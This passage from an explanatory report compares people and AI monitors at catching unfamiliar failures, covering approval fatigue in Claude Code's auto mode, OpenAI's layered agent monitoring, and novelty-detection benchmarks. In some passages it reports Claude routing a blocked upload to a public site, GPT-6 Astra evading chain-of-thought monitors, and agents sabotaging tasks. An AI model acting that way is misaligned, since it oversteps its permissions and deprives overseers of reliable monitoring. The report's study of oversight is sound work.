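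The test set also contained a higher proportion of problem conversations than real traffic, which affects how much work the flags would create for people. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a serious failure, and a judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag 900 real failures and about 10,000 harmless conversations, so only about 8% of the flagged conversations would contain a serious failure. A second judge with the same error rates could check the flagged conversations before people see them. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, people would receive 810 real failures and about 100 false alarms. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it would flag all the same conversations again and save people no time.

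### The habit of approving

The AI company Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, to these requests. Users approve 97% of them, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are probably safe.

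An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance did not decline over a session. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check let through, so asking them to approve everything as well would have added almost no protection.

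The testers had less to lose than a developer does, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own code. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if users interrupt it less. But a developer would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as these testers did to match the automated check. Many real users have also given up checking, so their realistic alternative to automated review is no review. By June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had written a rule that in effect let the agent run any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

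Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. The user's rules still apply first, except for those broad enough to allow almost anything. A classifier then checks whether each action is irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's environment. If not, the action goes ahead. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer route or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking about every action. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the user had to decide what to do next.

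So the actions that reach a person are the ones that look risky, whether or not they are unfamiliar. A completely new kind of action goes through if it looks harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it has too little information about the user's systems. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

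Anthropic also compared real sessions and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their mode, the comparison covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm. If the classifier, the safety systems and the grader all miss the same kind of harm, auto mode will look safer than it is.

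People seem more willing to push back on larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. They may reject a plan because they wanted something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch. But the difference supports having people decide what a system should do and having models check the individual steps, since models don't get bored.

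### When every car asks the same question

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco left about 130,000 customers without electricity and put traffic signals out across much of the city. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before going ahead. A few days later, Waymo said that its cars had got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the requests for confirmation had come in a concentrated spike. Some cars waited a long time for an answer and added to the congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

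Waymo's cars had met dark traffic signals before and had a rule for them, but so many cars had never met them at once. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and would now adapt them to the size of its fleet. It also said it was giving the cars information about power failures, so that they could cross more decisively, and revising its emergency procedures.

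A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a queue fails. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, each answer takes one minute, and 15 workers are on duty. Eight or nine workers are busy at any moment, and hardly any car waits. Then the power fails, and each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. The 15 workers can answer 15 requests a minute, so they take about 67 minutes to answer all 1,000 cars once. Each car therefore waits about 57 minutes for every ten it drives. Keeping the waits short would take about 100 workers, and over 90 of them would have nothing to do on a normal day.

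Even an accurate daily average of unfamiliar cases can be a poor guide to whether staff can keep up, because the cases may arrive in bursts. Suppose an insurer receives an average of 60 unfamiliar claims per working day, and its staff can review 80. If the claims arrive independently, they will exceed 80 on fewer than one day in 100. But if a hailstorm or a change to the claim form causes all of the month's 1,200 unfamiliar claims to arrive on one day, the staff will need 15 working days to review them.

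Unfamiliar cases often arrive in bursts, because a single cause can make many cases unfamiliar at once. A power failure darkens hundreds of signals, and a forger who finds a method that works will use it again. In the content moderation model from the last section, a congested queue could keep reviewers from ever seeing a harmful type of post, whereas in a burst of unfamiliar cases they may see the same question hundreds of times.

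This helps the case for letting models search. If a model can recognise that 1,200 strange claims have one cause, a person can read a dozen of them, work out what is going on and write a rule for the rest. Waymo's remedy similarly gave all the cars the same information so that fewer would need to request help. The drawback is that a bad rule affects every car in the fleet, whereas bad advice from a remote worker affects one car at one crossing. A model may also group cases that only look alike, and a person who reads only a dozen could easily miss the mistake.

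Someone who wants people to explore the unfamiliar could accept most of this. When unfamiliar cases come in bursts, that is a reason not to send each one to a person separately, but a person could still examine the first few. The router also needs a rule for what to do while nobody is available. Stopping is a safe choice for many machines, but a car that stops in an intersection may block a fire engine.

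### How OpenAI watches its own agents

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded the automated monitoring of its own models. Until then, it had concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system. Activation classifiers first inspect a model's internal activity every time it produces a token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use increasing amounts of computing power to examine what the agent did with its tools, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

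OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting concerning activity. If the monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing a training run by default costs money, but it avoids the problem Waymo had with blocked streets. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

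By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the system in layers, with activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. People thus see cases only after the earlier layers have filtered them. The trade publication IT Brief UK reported that in an earlier version, only interactions that looked problematic reached people, and that OpenAI could not yet measure with confidence how often it missed problems in open-ended real traffic.

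The order of the layers affects what the system can miss, because in the August design the investigators see only what the activation classifiers escalate. If the classifiers catch 95% of serious problems and the investigators confirm 99% of those, the system catches about 94%. Perfect investigators would raise this only to 95%. To find the other 5%, a person or a model has to look at activity that the classifiers passed as harmless.

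OpenAI lists several ways of checking the monitor: recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming (in which testers try to defeat the system) and audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents and simulated attacks show whether the monitor catches kinds of failure that someone already knows about or can imagine. An audit of real traffic can also uncover unfamiliar kinds, but only if it includes activity that no layer flagged. If it covers only flagged activity, OpenAI can learn how many alarms are false but not how many problems raised no alarm.

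Prepared tests have already missed new kinds of failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that a model trained for long-running tasks had failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had not caught before it went into limited internal use. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new evaluations. On this view, people should be responsible for responses like these.

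### Evidence the monitor never sees

A monitor can read all of an agent's output and still lack the document that would reveal a mistake. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from a collection of answers in which human annotators had marked the errors. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. An automated judge checked this reply three times without seeing the passages and found nothing wrong each time. When it was also shown the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

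They then tested three judges on a larger benchmark of claims, with and without the source documents. Each judge's score was the average of the share of faulty claims it flagged and the share of sound claims it left alone, so a judge that guesses scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The judges differed in price by a factor of 10 to 17, but the most expensive one did much worse without the sources than the cheapest one did with them.

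If a correct answer and a faulty one look identical to a judge, it can treat them differently only by chance. More intelligence doesn't help unless the judge knows something relevant from elsewhere, and this is as true of a person as of a model. If a forged invoice is a perfect copy of a real one, neither a model nor a human reviewer can detect it by looking, but either could detect it by checking with the garage. So the objection is more about what information the judge can get than about whether the judge is a model or a person. In practice people often have more information, as the traders did with their news and broker reports, but an organisation can change that.

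Kumar and colleagues also found that the judge needs only a small part of the evidence. The most relevant 11% of the source gave it 98% as much error-finding ability as the whole source. That is encouraging for anyone who has to pay for monitoring, although picking the relevant 11% may be hard when nobody knows what kind of failure to expect. (Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho, and most of the numerical predictions they made from their theory failed, so their measurements deserve more trust than the theory does.)

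Anthropic's experience fits these results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested auto mode with simulated attacks and found some that it missed. Anthropic improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public or private. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

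A monitor that lacks evidence can also do damage if a system acts on its reports. In one of Kumar's experiments, a model had to write text that met certain requirements, and it met 84% of them at first. After the model revised on the advice of a judge that could not see the requirements, the share fell to 70%. When the researchers instead told the model to revise without any advice, the share rose to 87%. This is one reason to have people investigate what a monitor finds before anyone changes the system in response.

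### Monitors that share a blind spot

The monitor may also be too similar to the system it watches. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and these monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside the companies, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). If the monitor and the agent learned from similar data, the monitor may classify an action as normal for the same reason that the agent took it. At the insurer, a search model that learned from the same past claims as the deciding model might also miss the forged invoices.

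The obvious reply is to use several different monitors. How much this helps depends on how far their mistakes overlap. If two monitors each read every case and each miss a share p of the problems, then the share that both miss is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p = 10%, two monitors with unrelated mistakes both miss only 1% of problems. With a correlation of 0.5 they both miss 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second monitor adds nothing. An organisation is therefore better off with a slightly worse monitor that fails on different cases than with a second copy of its best one. Both monitors have to read everything, though. A second monitor that sees only what the first one flagged can reduce false alarms but can't find anything the first one missed.

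Monitors can differ in what they read as well as in their training. Many now read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, which can show what the agent is trying to do when its actions alone look innocent.

OpenAI has found that this kind of monitoring is becoming less reliable. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, it said that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. These findings came largely from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. But in a statement quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, the company said it expects that if later models become harder to monitor in the same way, it will soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of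 misbehaviour with its current systems.

These results complicate Sheahan's prediction that the search for failures will improve as models do. Better models make better judges, but their own behavior can also be harder to evaluate. Nobody has shown which effect will be larger, and the answer probably differs by task. Sheahan's judges worked from what ChatGPT had told its users and how the users reacted, neither of which depends on visible reasoning. A monitor watching an agent for theft or sabotage has no unhappy user to alert it, so it relies more on the agent's visible reasoning. When that reasoning disappears, activation classifiers may make up for some of the loss because they inspect the model's internal activity instead of its text. OpenAI is looking into such alternatives.

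Defenders of automated search also want people to check the monitors. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test specific claims about its monitoring, including that monitors cover every internal use of the models, would detect an agent that had gone rogue, and can themselves be trusted. METR needed something similar in its own investigation because it found that the AI agents that did much of the analysis were often unreliable.

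Human spot checks work much better on what a monitor has found than on what it has missed. Sheahan's judges quote the passages behind each diagnosis, so a person can confirm one in a few minutes. To establish that an unflagged transcript contains nothing wrong, a person has to read it all, and a million tokens would take about 50 hours at 250 words a minute. People who audit agents at random must therefore either read short excerpts, which may leave out the step that mattered, or let another model choose which parts to read.

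## Who notices the unfamiliar better, people or models?

A random audit can put a forged invoice in front of a reviewer, and an automated search can put it in front of a model, but neither helps unless the reviewer or model notices that something is new. Several experiments from 2025 support the common assumption that people are better at this, at least for pictures. But those experiments tested models from around 2024, and most didn't measure how well people spot the same oddities. Other research has found that experts can look straight at something bizarre and miss it.

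The tests also differ in whether they measure novelty detection or skill at handling something already known to be new.

### Odd things in pictures

Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, built SalBench to test models that take both pictures and text as input. It contains 2,514 artificial grids of shapes and 2,001 photographs, each with one object that differs from all the others. For the photographs, a model gets a list of seven features, such as colour, size and orientation, and has to name the ones that set the odd object apart. Its F1 score, out of 100, falls when it misses correct features or names wrong ones. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o scored 89.2 on the grids but only 47.6 on the photographs, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about the same.

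Despite the paper's title, the models' main problem may have been describing how the odd object differed in the researchers' terms, rather than seeing it. Some of those terms, like "pattern" and "location", are rather vague. In two other versions of the task, the researchers gave the model the object's coordinates or drew a red box around it, which should have raised the scores a great deal if noticing the object were the hard part. But on photographs, GPT-4o scored 47.3 with the coordinates and 42.6 with the box, and Claude's best score was 53.9. Dahou and colleagues call the task trivial for people, but they don't compare the models' scores with a human score.

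*CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing novelty detection. It uses 361 photographs and screenshots from Reddit forums where people post confusing, annoying or unsafe things; 309 contain an anomaly and 52 are normal. The model has to describe anything wrong with the picture, without a list to choose from. GPT-4o had the best F1 score, at 51.2 with a plain request and 56.6 when asked to work through the picture in steps.

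The researchers then told each model what the anomaly was and asked why it was strange. All eight models gave a correct explanation more than 80% of the time. GPT-4o scored 28 at noticing that an expected object was missing, but 95 at explaining why its absence was odd. These models had the knowledge but failed to apply it when they looked at the picture. An insurer could have the same problem with a model that can explain why a theft claim needs a police report but doesn't notice when a file lacks one.

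CAVE can't measure how well people notice anomalies, because human answers define what counts as one. Each picture is also in the collection because somebody noticed something and posted it, so anomalies that everyone overlooked could not be included.

In *FlySearch* (Pardyl, Matuszek and colleagues, 2025), models controlled a simulated drone over a realistic city or forest. In 200 of the scenes, they had ten moves to find whatever seemed out of place, such as a giraffe in the city or a flying saucer in the forest. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, succeeding in 35.5% of scenes, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o managed about 27%. In one city scene, all three reported a yellow taxi instead of the tank next to it. In another, a model mistook a giraffe for a dog.

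A model could fail this test because it didn't recognise the anomaly or because it couldn't steer the drone to it. When the researchers named the object to look for, Gemini's success rate rose by about 11 percentage points to 46.5%. Failure to recognise the anomaly therefore explains some of its failures, but it still failed more than half the time even with the object named.

Pardyl and colleagues tested people only on searches for named objects. When the object was visible from the start, untrained volunteers found it in 66.7% of attempts in the city, compared with 41.5% for Gemini. In a harder version, where the object could be hidden from the starting point, people followed the streets and succeeded 60.8% of the time. The models mostly wandered, and the best of them succeeded 6.5% of the time. This is strong evidence that people searched more systematically than the models of 2024 and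 early 2025, but it doesn't show that they were better at noticing what was out of place.

| Test | Task | People | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahou and colleagues | Name how the odd object in a photograph differs | No score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 48.2 (F1) |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | Describe what is wrong in a picture | No score | GPT-4o, 56.6 (F1) |
| Pardyl and colleagues, anomalies | Find the thing that is out of place | No score | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 35.5% |
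| Pardyl and colleagues, city search | Find a named object that is in view | 66.7% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 41.5% |
| Pardyl and colleagues, harder search | Find a named object that may be hidden | 60.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6.5% |

### When an old label stops fitting

The model that mistook a giraffe for a dog had applied a familiar category to something outside it. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested how far people and models will stretch a category they have just learned. They were shown a picture of an object with an invented name, then an altered version, and rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) whether both could have that name. Some alterations changed the texture or background, while others removed parts or deformed the shape, in up to 20 steps. Thirty people gave 2,400 judgments on 800 pairs of pictures. The five models were GPT-4o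 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open models.

Human and model ratings largely agreed on which kinds of change mattered most, with parts and shape at the top. But the models were much more lenient. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, the average human rating had fallen below 3, while most models were still between 4 and 6. By the last step, people also rated objects unlike anything that exists about two points lower than familiar objects such as chairs, whereas the models rated the two groups about the same.

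There is no correct answer to whether a half-dismantled dax is still a dax, so the models' leniency isn't necessarily a mistake. The result of a follow-up test with Qwen2-VL, one of the small models, is harder to defend. When the researchers paired pictures of entirely different objects, the model still gave a 6 in 30% of cases, indicating that both could have the same name.

A router with this tendency would classify new cases as familiar ones and fail to send them to the people who are supposed to examine them. But all five models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their results are weak evidence of how a leading model would perform now.

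### How the gap has moved

In the late 2010s, the usual evidence that people handled unfamiliar cases better was that they could recognise distorted pictures that neural networks could not. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2018) found that a network trained on pictures with one kind of visual noise could do very well on that noise and fail on another kind, even when the two looked similar to a person. By 2021, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, from the same research group, reported that the best models beat people on most of its distortion tests, although the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. The models still made different mistakes from people, but blurred or noisy pictures are no longer good evidence of a human advantage.

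The gap closed much faster on puzzles designed to be new. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of how efficiently AI systems learn new skills. Each game shows a grid of coloured cells and gives the player a few controls but no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The designers excluded letters, numbers and recognisable objects. To check for novelty, they treated two games as probably too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs, according to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

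The score compares how many actions the AI needs with how many a fairly typical successful person needed on first meeting the game. If the person took h actions to finish a level and the AI took a, the AI's score for the level is

(h / a)²,

with a cap slightly above 1. An AI that needs twice as many actions therefore scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% overall. In a game with five levels, a model could earn that much by finishing only the easy first level with between three and four times as many actions as the person.

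Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up, in which a model can carry its own notes from one move to the next. With an adapter that also preserved its reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That was a launch-day figure, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize later revised five metrics. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it by December. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score under the standard set-up, at 81.2%.

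The adapter seems the fairer basis for a comparison with people, because a person playing a game also remembers what they were thinking a move ago. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official results. An organisation that runs its model on each case with no record of earlier ones is probably giving up some of this ability.

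The foundation advertises that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. The designers dropped games that did not meet this standard. Many games had six or more successful players, but an average person would not finish every game.

The results are good evidence that the best models can now learn a small, unfamiliar world at least as efficiently as most people. There is some reason to ask whether the models had learned the games in training, since Google's Gemini 3 had used the colour code of the foundation's earlier puzzles in its reasoning when nothing in its instructions mentioned that code. But 110 of the 135 games are private, and the designers deliberately made them unlike the public ones. The March paper had argued that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, stayed tied to what a model already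 knew about a field, but by September that contrast no longer held for games like these.

The games are much weaker evidence about noticing, because a player knows from the first screen that everything is new, and the game shows when a level has been won. A model reading a forged invoice gets no such signals. It has a ready-made description of the situation, "ordinary repair claim", and has to find evidence against it.

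### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested whether models can be relied on for things people find easy. Their 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Examples include counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, and listing the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. On a single try, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. For those five models, the chance of getting a whole family right, with four tries at each of the four questions, averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best at 92.4%.

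Small differences in accuracy grow quickly under this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind over sixteen tries.

The 86% doesn't show that people are more reliable, because the researchers never gave people the same test. Four people tried each original question once, with pen and paper, and were right 90.8% of the time on the questions that made it into the final set. That is lower than the best models' score on a single try, even though the selection favoured people in two ways. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, then dropped any that fewer than three of the four people could answer. If errors were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would get all sixteen answers right only 21% of the time. People would probably do better, since anyone who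 understands a question can usually handle its variants, but nobody knows by how much.

Most of these questions are not novel, but some of the model's mistakes involve failing to notice something unfamiliar. In about 8% of its wrong answers, the model either answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed. A claims model makes the same kind of mistake when it pays a claim because it looks like many earlier ones. People also make this mistake. When one question in the candidate set asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

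People and models tended to fail on different types of question. Across 19 types, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had trouble with counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its reliability by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 points on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models on a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy and also found consistent weaknesses.

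The models also often failed on the same questions. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant produced 78 errors in 108 tries, while the other three together produced only 11. This is an example of the shared blind spots discussed in the last section. People make different errors, which is a reason to keep them among the checkers even if they are less accurate on average.

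The weakness in vision is much greater in some models than in others. GPT-6.2 Astra got 90.2% of the vision families entirely right, Claude Fable 5.2 got 62.4%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from July 2026, got 4.1%. An insurer could buy any of the three to examine photographs of damaged cars.

### Storms outside the record

Weather forecasting shows what can happen when conditions go beyond the range of a model's training data. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, whereas traditional models solve the equations of physics. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. They removed all strong tropical cyclones (Categories 3 to 5) from one version's training data, then had that version forecast real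 storms of Category 5, the highest.

This version was about as accurate on ordinary weather as one trained on everything, so its average accuracy didn't reveal how poorly it handled storms stronger than any it had seen. It could tell that such a storm was coming, but it badly underestimated how strong the storm would get. Versions whose training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean basin did fairly well on strong storms there, apparently because they could apply what they had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

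*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result with real record-breaking weather, rather than novelty created artificially by removing data. The study compared several leading AI models with the European weather centre's main physics-based model. The AI models had larger errors on record heat, cold and wind, and the further a temperature went beyond the old record, the more they tended to underestimate how extreme it was.

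Meanwhile, AI has become very good at forecasting hurricanes. Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of storms better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center through 6 September of the 2026 season, by up to 30% at five days ahead, and did about as well on their strength. Michael Lowry reported these results in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026). They don't conflict with the other two studies. Nearly every hurricane resembles some earlier storm in strength, so a model can have the best record over a season and still be the wrong one to trust on the day a storm breaks all records. (DeepMind's model is also newer than those in the two studies, and may extrapolate better.)

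These studies compared AI models with physical equations, which hold for a storm of any strength. Like the AI models, a forecaster working from experience alone has never seen an unprecedented storm. A person can recognize that today's conditions are outside the range of past records and decide to rely on the physics. But a simple program that compares the forecast with those records could also detect such conditions.

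### What people miss when they are looking for something else

People often fail to see an obvious object when their attention is on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), about half of the viewers counting basketball passes in a video didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

Experts can also miss the unfamiliar. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, small lumps that can be cancerous, in a series of chest scans. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. People without medical training did worse.

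Missing a picture of a gorilla in a lung scan would harm no patient, so Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, repeated the experiment with a medically important finding. Fifty radiologists checked scans for lung nodules, and the last scan contained a breast tumour nine centimetres across. Two thirds of them missed it, and more experienced radiologists were no more likely to see it. But when the researchers asked a different group of 30 radiologists to look for a broad range of abnormalities, only 3% missed the tumour.

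The difference between 66% and 3% came from the instructions, and it is larger than most of the differences between people and models in this section. An insurer whose reviewers decide whether each claim meets the policy terms should expect them to miss a strange invoice that has no bearing on that question. If it asks them to report anything odd, they may well see it. A program built only to find nodules would likewise have missed the gorilla and the tumour every time. Bhagwatkar's and Pardyl's groups told their models to look for anomalies, so the fair human comparison is with the radiologists who had the broad instruction.

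Broad instructions are hard to follow for hours on end. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had servicemen spend two hours watching a pointer move in regular steps around a blank dial and press a key when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed around 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. This decline in detection is one of the best-known findings in attention research. Anthropic's testers likewise rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

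Mackworth's servicemen knew they were watching for a double jump. Watching for something that nobody has described is presumably even harder. A model has a clear advantage here, because an organisation can run it afresh on each case with the same open question, so it checks the 100,000th claim as thoroughly as the first. Its performance is then steady but not necessarily good, since a model that can't tell a tank from a taxi will miss the tank every time.

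### Where people still have an edge

People probably still notice the unfamiliar better than models do when it appears in a physical scene, such as a part missing from a machine or damage in the wrong place for the accident described, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that they do. The best models of late 2026 are far more reliable on visual questions than small models, but perception remains their main weakness, and extra reasoning doesn't help much. The size of people's advantage is uncertain because the tests that showed models failing badly at anomalies used models that are now two years old and didn't measure how well people do.

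People no longer have an advantage in learning how an unfamiliar system works when the system is small, follows fixed rules and shows whether an attempt succeeded. They are clearly worse than models at monitoring for long periods. They are also in a worse position to spot a pattern spread across many cases, such as an invoice template that the cases share.

Reviewers may also have information that the model lacks, as the traders did. A reviewer who used to work in a garage may know that a certain part doesn't come in the size listed on the invoice. That advantage would last until somebody gave the model the parts catalogue.

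The insurer most needs to know whether experienced reviewers or a current model would be quicker to recognise a new kind of fraud among thousands of ordinary claims when neither had been told to expect one. Nobody seems to have measured this. The insurer could test it by inventing a fraud and planting examples in the queue. It would have to record who flagged the planted claims as strange separately from who decided them correctly, and compare the results under the usual instructions with the results under a request to report anything odd.

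In such a test, once a reviewer recognises one planted claim, other claims involving the same fraud are no longer new to them. The insurer would therefore need several invented frauds, and reviewers who don't talk to each other until the test is over. A model run separately on each claim would not learn from the first example unless somebody passed it on, so the insurer could reuse the same fraud with the model many times. In real work, a reviewer's ability to learn from a single example and warn colleagues is an advantage, but a test that scored only first sightings would not measure it.

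## Can a model tell which cases to hand over?

Even a reviewer who would recognise a forged invoice at once can't catch it if the router never sends it to them. The router has to choose which claims to send before anyone has looked at them, using only what it can compute from the claim and from the model that would otherwise decide it. There are several ways to do this, and each misses some kinds of unfamiliar claim.

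### How a system flags unfamiliar input

The simplest signal is the probability the model gives to its most likely answer. If the possible answers are "fraud" and "genuine", the model is least sure at 50%.

This probability need not fall as cases get stranger, and may even rise. Suppose a model has learned from claims of up to $10,000 that larger claims are more often fraudulent. It gives a claim of x dollars the score s = x/2,000 − 4, and converts the score to a probability of fraud with the standard formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). An $8,000 claim gets 50% and a $10,000 claim gets 73%. A $40,000 claim, four times the largest in the training data, gets 99.99999%. The formula extends the trend to claims of this size even though the model has no evidence about them.

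Many neural networks behave the same way. In a common type, each unit passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If you move an input to such a network away from the training data in a straight line, each answer's score eventually changes at a constant rate. Unless two answers tie for the fastest growth, the lead of the fastest-growing score increases without limit, and that answer's probability approaches 100%. A photograph may never be that far from the training data, because pixel values have a maximum, but nothing in the network's design makes its confidence fall as inputs become less familiar.

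A router can instead measure how far a case lies from the training data. It usually does this in feature space, by comparing the numbers that the network computes from each case on the way to an answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, 2024), a thesis on fraud detection, estimates how densely the training cases of each class lie around a new case. If the density is too low for both "fraud" and "genuine", the case goes to a person. Another system in the thesis multiplies the model's scores by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the density falls. With a multiplier of 0.01, the score of the $40,000 claim drops from 16 to 0.16, and its probability of fraud to 54%.

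This works only if the new case looks unusual in the features the network has kept. If the typeface of an invoice never helped to sort past claims, the network may discard it, and a forgery with an odd typeface will then look like a genuine invoice. False alarms are also a problem. A threshold that flags 1% of familiar claims would flag about 1,000 of the insurer's claims a month, half of what its staff can review.

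Disagreement between models is another possible signal. A developer can train an ensemble, a group of models that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. Their answers converge where data is plentiful but can differ where it is sparse, so a wide spread of answers suggests that the case is unfamiliar. But because the models share their data and design, they may all extend a trend in the same direction. Ten versions of the model in the example, with slightly different slopes, would all give a near-certain answer on the $40,000 claim.

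With a language model, a router can also ask how confident the model is, or ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Repetition exposes errors that come from chance but not errors that the model makes every time. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged whether AI agents were secretly sabotaging their tasks. The model gave the same answer in all five tries on 62% of the transcripts. Agreement scored 0.56 at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing. A predictor that could look up whether the model's other answers to the same question were right scored 0.90, so most of the errors came from the transcript rather than from chance. A confidence estimator trained on the model's reasoning and answers scored 0.665.

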